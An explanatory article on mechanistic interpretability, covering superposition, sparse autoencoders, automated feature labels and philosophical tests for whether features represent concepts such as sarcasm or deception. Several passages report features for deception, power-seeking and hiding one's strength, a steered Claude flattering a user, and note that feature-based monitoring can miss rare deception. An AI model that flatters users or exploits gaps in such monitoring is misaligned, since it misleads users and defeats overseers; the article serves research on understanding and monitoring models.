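# What interpretability features show about abstract concepts in language models, and what a full account of model internals would require

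## How language models hold information and what a feature is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure. Training sets the values of billions of numerical weights, and no one decides in advance what any of them will represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies those weights, and the numbers they produce, to try to work out how a model arrives at its output. Much of the work since 2023 has focused on finding features, which are patterns inside a model that respond to something recognisable in the text, such as a landmark, a programming error or a lie.

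### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The embedding is the starting value of a vector that runs through the whole model at that token's position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, while the stream itself does no processing. The vector has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

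Each layer makes two additions. The attention part moves information between positions. In "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", the vector at the last position starts out as the embedding of "of" and nothing more, so anything about the tower has to arrive there through attention. The other part, the feed-forward network or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately and transforms what is already there. By the count in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide, the feed-forward networks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters. Leaving out a rescaling step, the whole scheme is

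$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and the other two terms are what that layer's two parts add. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out.

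An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. Because layers add to the stream without overwriting it, the activation after layer 20 is the sum of the original embedding and forty later contributions, two from each layer. The activation shows only the total, and most methods in this field are attempts to split it into meaningful parts.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

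The obvious pieces to try are neurons. The MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. The original transformer used the ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

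Some neurons in image-recognition networks have a clear meaning, such as "curve here", but this seems to be rare in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Larger components are no better as units of meaning. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that attention heads are also polysemantic and that some representations may span several layers.

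The difficulty with the residual stream is more basic, because its individual entries have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream's coordinate system, and rotating every matrix that interacts with it to match, would change the value of every entry but leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. The choice of axes is therefore arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect the 700th number in the stream to mean anything by itself.

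### Directions in activation space

A direction still exists after that kind of rotation. An activation with $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow of length one in that space. The dot product $w \cdot h$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along a direction $w$. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis.

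The best-known early evidence that directions carry meaning came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". The generalisation of this finding is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Sharkey and colleagues give, it makes two claims: a model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors, and it represents the intensity of a concept by the length of its vector. In symbols,

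$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i$$

where $x$ is the input text, $w_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, and $\alpha_i(x)$ says how strongly the concept is present.

An MLP first takes the dot product of the residual stream with each neuron's weights, so the next layer can pick out information that lies along a direction in a single step. This gives a mechanical reason to expect models to represent concepts as directions. The hypothesis has a weak version (some concepts are directions) and a strong one (all are), and the strong one looks false. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review work that found days of the week and months arranged in circles, which need a plane rather than a single direction, though the interpretation of the circles is contested. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat linearity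 as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

### More directions than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. This limit is tight for a language model. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by a hundred to one. The superposition hypothesis is that models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

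The smallest instructive case, which Shi and colleagues also work through, has three features in a plane. Place three arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = (-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}), \quad w_3 = (-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$$

The dot product of any two of the three directions is $-\tfrac12$. Suppose feature 1 is active at strength 2 and the others are off. The activation is $2w_1 = (2, 0)$, and its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative values are interference, which occurs because the directions for features 2 and 3 are not orthogonal to the direction for feature 1. A ReLU sets both to zero, leaving the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features without error, as long as only one is active at a time.

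If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation is $w_1 + w_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Each active feature adds 1 to its own reading and subtracts ½ from the other's, so each reading is half the feature's true strength. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0 but leaves the other two readings at 0.5. If all three features are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no method could tell from the activation whether all three features are active or none are.

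Everything therefore depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three is independently active 1% of the time, then on the occasions when anything is active at all, more than one is active only about once in a hundred. Sparse features make overlap cheap. More dimensions help too. For $n$ arrows of length one in $d$ dimensions, a classical result, the Welch bound, says that the worst overlap between any pair must be at least

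$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

which is exactly ½ for the triangle. For a million arrows in 10,000 dimensions the floor drops to about 0.01.

Networks can find such arrangements through training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. When five features had to fit into two dimensions and were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it also represented others, using directions that were not all perpendicular. Networks without a ReLU at the output never did this. The experimenters chose these features in advance, and superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons alone cannot confirm it, since they can arise in other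 ways.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does store features in this way, researchers have to recover them from its activations without knowing the directions or how many there are. The most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much simpler network trained on the model's activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard version.

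The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes one number for each of $F$ candidate features, where $F$ is much larger than the number of dimensions:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot x + b_i^{\text{enc}})$$

Here $w_i^{\text{enc}}$ is the direction the encoder uses to detect feature $i$, and $b_i^{\text{enc}}$ is an offset that sets how strong the signal must be before the feature counts as on. The resulting list of $F$ numbers, almost all of them zero, is the sparse code. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

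$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, w_i^{\text{dec}}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $b^{\text{dec}}$ is a constant starting point, and $w_i^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds when it is on. The set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of activations:

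$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \|w_i^{\text{dec}}\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of each decoder vector, $\|w_i^{\text{dec}}\|$, because otherwise training could lower it by making every $f_i$ tiny and every decoder vector longer to compensate.

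In the triangle example, the code (2, 0, 0) rebuilds the activation (2, 0) perfectly, but so does (3, 1, 1), because the three arrows sum to zero and adding one of each changes nothing. When there are more features than dimensions, there are always infinitely many such codes. The penalty is $2\lambda$ for the first code and $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature. The penalty also biases the values of active features downwards. Even with the right directions, the loss for this activation is lowest when feature 1 has the value $2 - \lambda/2$, slightly below its true strength. Later designs avoid this bias in various ways. TopK autoencoders, for instance, drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest entries.

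An SAE of this kind also has the limits of a ReLU. If its directions are the three triangle directions and its offsets are zero, it encodes the activation $w_1 + w_2$ as (0.5, 0.5, 0) and reconstructs it at half the proper length. A slower algorithm that searched for the sparsest possible explanation would get (1, 1, 0). Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker tool partly because a stronger one might extract features that the model's own layers cannot. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should have similar abilities.

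Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Researchers choose the dictionary size, so it is not a count of what the model contains. Shi and colleagues estimate that about 12 million entries in the largest dictionary ever became active. They call the entries "latents" to leave open whether each one matches a feature of the model. Templeton and colleagues, like most people in the field, call them features.

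### Labels and tests

An SAE produces numbered directions without names. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and describe what those passages have in common. Language models increasingly write these descriptions. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the description fit each passage, from 0 (unrelated to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature). A label made this way summarizes the inputs that activate the feature, and the procedure does not test how the feature affects later layers.

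Researchers can also use a probe to test for a concept they have chosen. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on activations from labelled examples to predict whether the concept is present. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, or amplifying one already present, to see how the output changes. Ablation means removing a feature or component to see what stops working. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing a neuron that detected French text raised a small model's loss (its prediction error) by 8%. Removing such a neuron from a model about a hundred times larger raised that model's loss by only 0.2%.

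A circuit is a set of connected components, such as attention heads, MLP layers or features, that together carry out an identifiable computation. A well-known example is a pair of attention heads that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

Researchers have not agreed on what a direction must do to count as a "feature". Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to affect the behaviour associated with it. In looser usage, any pattern that responds to a recognisable property is a feature, and whether it affects behaviour is a separate empirical question. Sharkey and colleagues think the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

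Researchers now have dictionaries of millions of features, some labeled with abstract concepts such as deception, sarcasm and inner conflict. They disagree about what such a feature shows. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the mere existence of a deception feature, since a model can hold information about lies without being disposed to tell any. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the excitement of 2023 gave way within two years to doubts about whether the features were as clear-cut as their labels. A feature labeled "deception" might track deception wherever it occurs, or only certain words that tend to accompany it. The model might use that information to choose its next word, or the information might be present in the activations without any effect.

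## What it takes for an internal pattern to represent an idea

The philosophical essay *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes representations from information by whether they can be false. Information, in this sense, is whatever one can learn from the causal history of an event or object, so it is always true. Smoke carries information about fire because anyone who sees the smoke can infer the fire, but it does not represent fire. A warm rock and a thermometer both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of representing it, so only the thermometer can be wrong, for example by getting stuck at 20 degrees.

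A feature label rests on a correlation, so at first it is evidence only that the feature indicates a property, as smoke indicates fire. Philosophers have tried to say what else a pattern needs to count as representing the property, and some have turned their answers into experiments.

### Information, use and error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the text if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. "Pattern" here means the activations at one place in the model across many inputs, because a single activation is informative only relative to some way of decoding it.

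A probe tests the first condition. Let $Z$ be the property, $h$ the activation and $L$ the probe's average loss on new examples. Then

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\geq\; H(Z) - L$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation, $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and $I(Z;h)$ is the information that the activation carries. If half the sentences in a collection are sarcastic, $H(Z)$ is one bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about sarcasm.

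Use is harder to test, because nobody knows how the later layers read the activation. Harding substitutes probes for those layers. The experimenter edits the activation so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give roughly the same predictions as before. If the model was using the information, its output should get worse in the way expected from losing that information. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. An edit that removes information about singular and plural should bring both closer to 50%. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output may be worse, but the model is still choosing a singular verb, so the edit has damaged something other than the information about singular and plural.

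For the third condition, Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classes "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The model may have mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, a researcher would edit only the part of the activation that the probes use, until they classify the word as a noun, and then check whether BERT rates the sentence as more grammatical. This test distinguishes a model that gets parts of speech wrong from one whose activations contain no information about them.

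Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, has an almost identical information condition and similar requirements about use, but leaves out the third condition, misrepresentation. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should explain a system's failures as representation explains its successes. Yetman answers that neither explains anything on its own, so a diagnostic list doesn't need it. *Use and usability* (2026), which covers neuroscience as well as AI, allows for error before anyone has shown use. Once researchers specify what format the rest of the system can read, such as linear directions, even the best possible decoder of that format will make some mistakes, and those can count as misrepresentations. The dispute matters less than it seems to for experiments on features, because a successful test for error is also evidence of use. If correcting a feature repairs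 the model's answer, the later layers must have been reading it.

Harding presents the conditions as building blocks for a theory, and the tests as ideals that experiments can only approximate, because no one can train every plausible probe or control for every other property. When two properties nearly always occur together, it may be indeterminate which of them the pattern represents. This problem is especially likely with abstract ideas. Sarcasm, for example, tends to come with exaggeration, complaint and an informal style, and a feature could be responding to any of these.

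For abstract ideas, a pattern's effects matter more than its causes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that most theories of mental content explain what a state represents by what brings it about (information), what it brings about (use), or both. Information works well for perception, where an edge-detecting neuron responds to edges, but less well for concepts like addition or democracy. Use works better for these concepts, though it often leaves several interpretations open.

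### Standards for belief

A model can represent an idea without believing anything about it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when a model can be said to mark a statement internally as true and to use that mark when it produces text. They propose four standards, each a matter of degree.

The first is accuracy, meaning that the decoded beliefs should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. An earlier experiment by Azaria and Mitchell shows why accuracy is not enough. Their probes separated true statements from false ones well, but the data contained no negated sentences like "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. This happened even when the probes had some training on other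 negated sentences. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth in the original data but not when the wording changed.

Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. A model that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the decoding method should work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can check coherence without knowing which statements are true. But other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", are coherent too, so coherence alone cannot show that a pattern represents truth.

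Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. The last standard, use, resembles Harding's. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, a model that was using the belief should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain. Use is harder to establish for belief than for grammar, because more true beliefs would help a model either inform or mislead its reader, and the outputs would be quite different in each case.

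### An active concept is not yet an attitude

Philosophers call a belief a propositional attitude, meaning a stance, such as believing, wanting or supposing, towards a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a model identifies neither the proposition nor the stance. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the proposition, we would still need to know the stance, because a model that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

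A feature labelled "deception" may be active because the model is deceiving someone, represents the user as probably lying, or is processing a spy novel. A developer would need to respond differently to each case, but the label fits all three. A feature may also track the model's own behaviour, as in Chalmers's example of a "sycophancy" feature that is active when the model flatters the user. A person can flatter without having the concept of flattery, and the feature might likewise track flattery without representing the concept.

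Sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts than propositions. A few entries in an autoencoder's dictionary may stand for whole propositions, but Chalmers thinks there cannot be one for every proposition a model could represent. More plausibly, researchers will have to find out how the model combines concepts. As a step in this direction, Feng and colleagues used one set of probes to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together, these probes can recover a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy" from the activations. The method works only for the kinds of statement that researchers have prepared for. Neither it nor published work on autoencoders offers an obvious way to tell goals from beliefs.

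### The case that features amount to understanding

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) makes a more positive case, based on the view that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. It distinguishes three tiers of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects the many appearances of one thing or property. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and can include keeping track of a situation as it changes. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. The paper's main example of this tier is a small network trained on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around as they would on a clock with 113 hours. The network first memorised its training examples. After around 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose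 sharply to nearly 100%, because it had learned to treat numbers as angles and add the rotations.

Features belong to the conceptual tier. Beckmann and Queloz use as an example the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to the bridge across languages, descriptions and images, and reaches its highest values only for the bridge. Amplifying it changes what the model writes. The feature can also misrepresent its input. According to one influential theory, a state has the function of representing something if a selection process has kept it for that purpose. Training is such a process, since it preserves the internal states that improve prediction. If training has given the feature the function of representing this bridge, responding to another bridge is an error. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model has a functional analogue of conceptual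 understanding.

A sceptic can accept that a variable inside a model correlates with the bridge and still deny that it represents the bridge. Any system that learns to predict the products of a complicated process will break the problem into internal variables, and it can compress the data efficiently only if those variables correlate with real ones. We should therefore expect to find a variable that correlates with the bridge, whether or not it is about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a related objection that uses climate models as an example. Jet streams can emerge in a climate model's simulated atmosphere even if the model has no variable for them, and a suitable classifier could detect them in its numbers, but nobody concludes from this that the model understands jet streams.

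They reply that some internal states do more than correlate, because the model uses them to produce its output. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello without being shown the board or the rules. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. Linear probes for black and white discs did badly, while more complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, which left open the possibility that the complex probes were largely working out the board for themselves. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes were almost perfectly accurate when trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of "black" from "white". Both groups also edited the board in the activations, for example by changing a disc's colour, and the model produced moves that were legal only on the edited board. This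 comes close to what Harding asks for, because the rules of the game determine in advance how the output should change.

The causal evidence for the bridge feature is less specific. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts that this result, together with the feature's responses across languages and images, supports a claim about recognising the bridge. But amplification beyond the normal range does not by itself establish a general recognition mechanism, or every inference about the bridge. Wu also distinguishes having a concept from being able to acquire one. Two systems could have the same map of six locations and the same method for finding routes, and so answer every question about the map identically. Yet when both receive reports about a different network, one might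 draw a new map while the other keeps the old one. Questions about the first map could not reveal this difference. Similarly, a feature that tracks sarcasm perfectly would not show that the model could learn an unfamiliar form of irony from examples.

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) respond to critics who hold that "understanding" is the wrong word for any language model because a mathematical description of its computation is already complete. They give the case of a doctor who must decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis. The mathematics describes good and bad diagnoses equally well, so to tell them apart the doctor has to ask whether the model's process follows the causes of the disease or only superficial patterns in medical text. This is a question about understanding, even if the doctor doesn't use the word. The argument shows that people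 who rely on models need some such distinction, but whether a given feature reflects understanding or only superficial patterns is an empirical question.

### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz add a major caveat to their own case, which is that a model runs many mechanisms in parallel and these vary widely in quality. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one pathway that estimated the answer at about 92 and another that determined that it ends in 5. Researchers also found a circuit that processes the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the content can override it, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success at a task cannot show whether a model relies on a unifying principle or many shortcuts.

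In their later paper, Queloz and Beckmann extend this point to single concepts. The "Texas feature" that researchers describe in Claude is a group of related features that together play one role. Queloz and Beckmann therefore argue that understanding requires sound circuitry for the task, which the model must use reliably and which must control its output.

Backup components complicate tests of whether a model uses an internal pattern. When GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", certain attention heads copy "Mary" into the prediction. If researchers suppress one of these heads, backup heads in later layers compensate. So if suppressing a component doesn't change the output, the model may not have been using it, or other components may have compensated.

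### Five levels of claim

These criteria yield five different claims that a researcher could make about a feature. Take a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "sarcasm".

The weakest claim, that the feature responds to sarcasm, requires only Harding's information condition. To test it, researchers collect sarcastic and sincere sentences that were not used to write the label, and check whether the feature is more active on the sarcastic ones. If there is no difference, the label is wrong.

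A feature for complaints or for exaggeration could pass that test, so the next claim is that the feature responds selectively to sarcasm. Testing this requires comparing the same words in different contexts. "Great, another three-hour meeting" is sarcastic from an employee who has grumbled about meetings all week and sincere from one who looks forward to them. A selective feature would be active in the first context and inactive in the second. It would also be inactive on sincere complaints and active on deadpan sarcasm, sarcasm in other languages and sarcasm about unfamiliar subjects. A feature that was equally active whenever "great" began a sentence would fail, much as the truth probes failed on negation.

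The third level is influence on behaviour. If amplifying the feature makes the model's replies sarcastic, or makes the model interpret sincere remarks as sarcastic, the feature influences what the model does. Researchers should compare this effect with that of adding random directions of the same size. If the feature has no greater effect, the experiment does not support a specific influence, and if this holds across contexts and a reasonable range of strengths, the claim of a specific influence is false. A feature can pass this test without being selective, since a direction for sarcastic-sounding vocabulary might also make the replies sound sarcastic.

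To show that the model's own computation uses the feature, researchers have to test it at the strengths it normally has. They could give the model a film review that reads "Just what the world needed, a fourth sequel" and ask whether the reviewer was pleased. With the feature removed, the model should start answering yes, while its answers about sincere reviews, and about which film the reviewer saw, stay the same. Harding's third condition suggests also taking a sarcastic review that the model misreads, raising the feature to its normal level for sarcasm, and seeing whether the answer becomes correct. If every kind of answer got worse, that would be weak evidence, since it would suggest that the edit had damaged the model generally. One failed ablation would not refute the claim, because backup mechanisms can compensate for the missing feature. The claim would be refuted if the model detected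 sarcasm as well as before and no other component had changed to make up for the loss. The Othello experiments reach this level of evidence for the state of the board, while the evidence that Beckmann and Queloz cite for the bridge feature reaches only the third level.

The strongest claim is that the feature works as the human concept does. People who understand sarcasm know that the speaker means something other than the literal words and expects the listener to notice, which is why a sarcastic remark is not a lie. They can also tell who is being sarcastic and about what, so the concept has to be usable in propositions of the kind Chalmers describes. To support this claim, researchers would need to show that the same feature or family of features helps the model infer from a sarcastic film review that the reviewer disliked the film, was not lying, and might mislead a literal-minded reader.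 Removing it should impair all three inferences. If removal impaired only the first, and the others relied on unrelated mechanisms, the feature would be closer to one that makes the model read praise as criticism. The model as a whole might still handle sarcasm well, but labeling that feature "sarcasm" would overstate what it does.

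## Evidence from what activates a feature

Most claims about features start from a list of the passages that activate them most strongly. The best-known lists come from Templeton and colleagues, who applied sparse autoencoders, previously used on small experimental models, to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model.

### The search through Claude 3 Sonnet

The team chose the model's middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. They trained the autoencoders on ordinary text, not on images or the human–assistant dialogues used to tune Claude. Over a sample of ten million tokens, about 2% of the entries in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest never activated.

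Nobody can read millions of features, so the researchers searched for interesting ones. Usually they wrote a prompt about a concept and looked at which features were most active on one word. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were features for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The top features on a prompt often had more to do with punctuation or particular words than with its subject, so the researchers also used sets of prompts and kept only features active on all of them and inactive on a contrasting set.

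Templeton and colleagues examined four of the simpler features: those for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus graded roughly 1,000 activations on the 0-to-3 scale. The strong activations all fit their labels well, but the weaker ones fit less well. The bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The transit feature was strongly active on trains, ferries and wormholes, and weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts. The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the poorer fit at low strengths. The model may use the strength of a feature to represent confidence, overlapping directions may interfere with one another, the autoencoder may separate features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strengths.

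The study also compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on new text, and its predictions were significantly better for the features. Because the samples were random, this is good evidence that features are easier to describe than neurons, but it does not show that most of the descriptions are right. For 82% of the features checked, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most of these features did not simply duplicate a neuron.

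### The abstract features

The most thoroughly tested abstract feature responds to errors in code. The researchers first noticed it on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function. It was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It was inactive on "turn rihgt" in walking directions, so it was not detecting typos in general. It also responded to division by zero, invalid inputs and programs that exited with an error. The team concluded that it represents a broad range of code errors, though probably not all of them. A second programming feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers. It was active on a function called "bar" if "bar" performed addition or called another function that did, and inactive if "bar" multiplied.

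These experiments test selectivity, because the word stays the same while the property changes. The features for social and psychological ideas were tested less in this way. They include features for inner conflict, sarcastic praise, sycophantic praise, the desire to seize power, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength, as well as several for people deceiving others. The evidence about what activates them is mainly the examples that activate them most strongly. For sarcastic praise, these include an online comment telling someone that their massive intellect is wasted on the site. Such examples fit the label, but they would also fit "exaggerated praise". The dictionary has separate features for flattery and for the inflated language of advertisements, which is some evidence that the sarcasm feature tracks something narrower. The study does not report a test in which the same compliment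 is sincere in one context and sarcastic in another.

A feature's responses across languages and to images are harder to explain by particular words. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active feature on average over the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each language shown, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. A feature for backdoors in software responded to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive, although the autoencoder's training data included no images. These pictures share no vocabulary with a discussion of software, so the feature must respond to something more general than words. However, the researchers selected the images by hand and had to filter out other features that were active on many images regardless of content.

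The team also mapped which features have similar directions. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are near the bridge feature, with Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away. Around the inner-conflict feature, a region about balancing trade-offs is close to one about opposing principles and legal conflict, while a region about emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt is more distant. In its public summary, Anthropic adds relationship breakups and the phrase "catch-22" to the neighbours of inner conflict, and concludes that the model's organisation of concepts corresponds at least somewhat to human ideas of similarity. That is a reasonable reading, though related subjects also tend to appear in the same texts, which could make their directions similar too. The map also changes with the size of the dictionary. The smallest dictionary has one San Francisco feature, which becomes two in the middle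 one and eleven in the largest.

The study also used steering to test whether these features affect what the model writes. With the code-error feature at three times its highest recorded value, Claude predicted an error message for correct code. At minus five times that value, it predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without the fault. With the sycophantic-praise feature at five times its maximum, Claude lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude had also agreed to "forget" a word, which it cannot do. Raising the inner-conflict feature to twice its maximum made it reveal the word and admit that it could not forget it. Anthropic took such results to show that the features shape behaviour and do not merely correlate with concepts. The results support the claim that these features influence Claude's output on these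 prompts, but the effects usually required values outside the normal range, and the confession would have been hard to predict from the label "inner conflict". Later research has tested steering effects more systematically.

### Concepts with no feature

Templeton and colleagues also started from known concepts and looked for matching features. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on the phrase's last token, and had Sonnet describe what activates each one. A person then judged whether any description was specific to the concept. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary.

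Whether a concept had its own feature depended strongly on how often it appeared in text. Common chemical elements almost always had one, and rare elements did not. Cities, animals and foods followed the same pattern. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency exceeded roughly one over the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. The researchers think they may be orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that extracting every feature at every layer with current methods would take far more computing power than training the model did.

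A model can represent a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Monitoring a model through its features can therefore miss concepts. Even if no deception feature is active, the model may still represent a rare form of deception through a combination of features that nobody has labelled, or in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

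### How automated labels are written and scored

The standard method for labelling components began with individual neurons. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), reports that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-4 the passages that most strongly activated each neuron in GPT-2 XL and asked it to describe the pattern. A second model, the simulator, then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more.

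Researchers have since applied the method to sparse autoencoder features and added simpler tests. In a detection test, a model is given a label and a passage and predicts whether the passage would activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, certain tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens activated the feature. Like the original score, these tests measure how well a label predicts activations. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may partly reflect the simulator's ability to detect patterns.

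There is also no known correct explanation to check a feature's label against. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop in which language models both write the explanations and grade them. It uses agreement between three models as a substitute for a correct answer, while acknowledging that the models may share biases. Low scores are also hard to interpret. The label may have missed a surface pattern, such as a recurring word fragment, or a shared context, such as topic or tone. Or the feature may have no coherent pattern, and the label may be as good as possible. Sometimes two features divide a concept arbitrarily, and each looks sensible until someone compares them.

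The choice of examples can hide all of these problems. If the labelling model is given only the twenty strongest activations, it has no information about what the feature does on the thousands of weaker ones. *DECODE* therefore takes twenty examples per feature, five from each quarter of the ranking by strength. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports that the most interpretable features stay accurate from their strongest examples to their weakest, while accuracy for the others drops more sharply.

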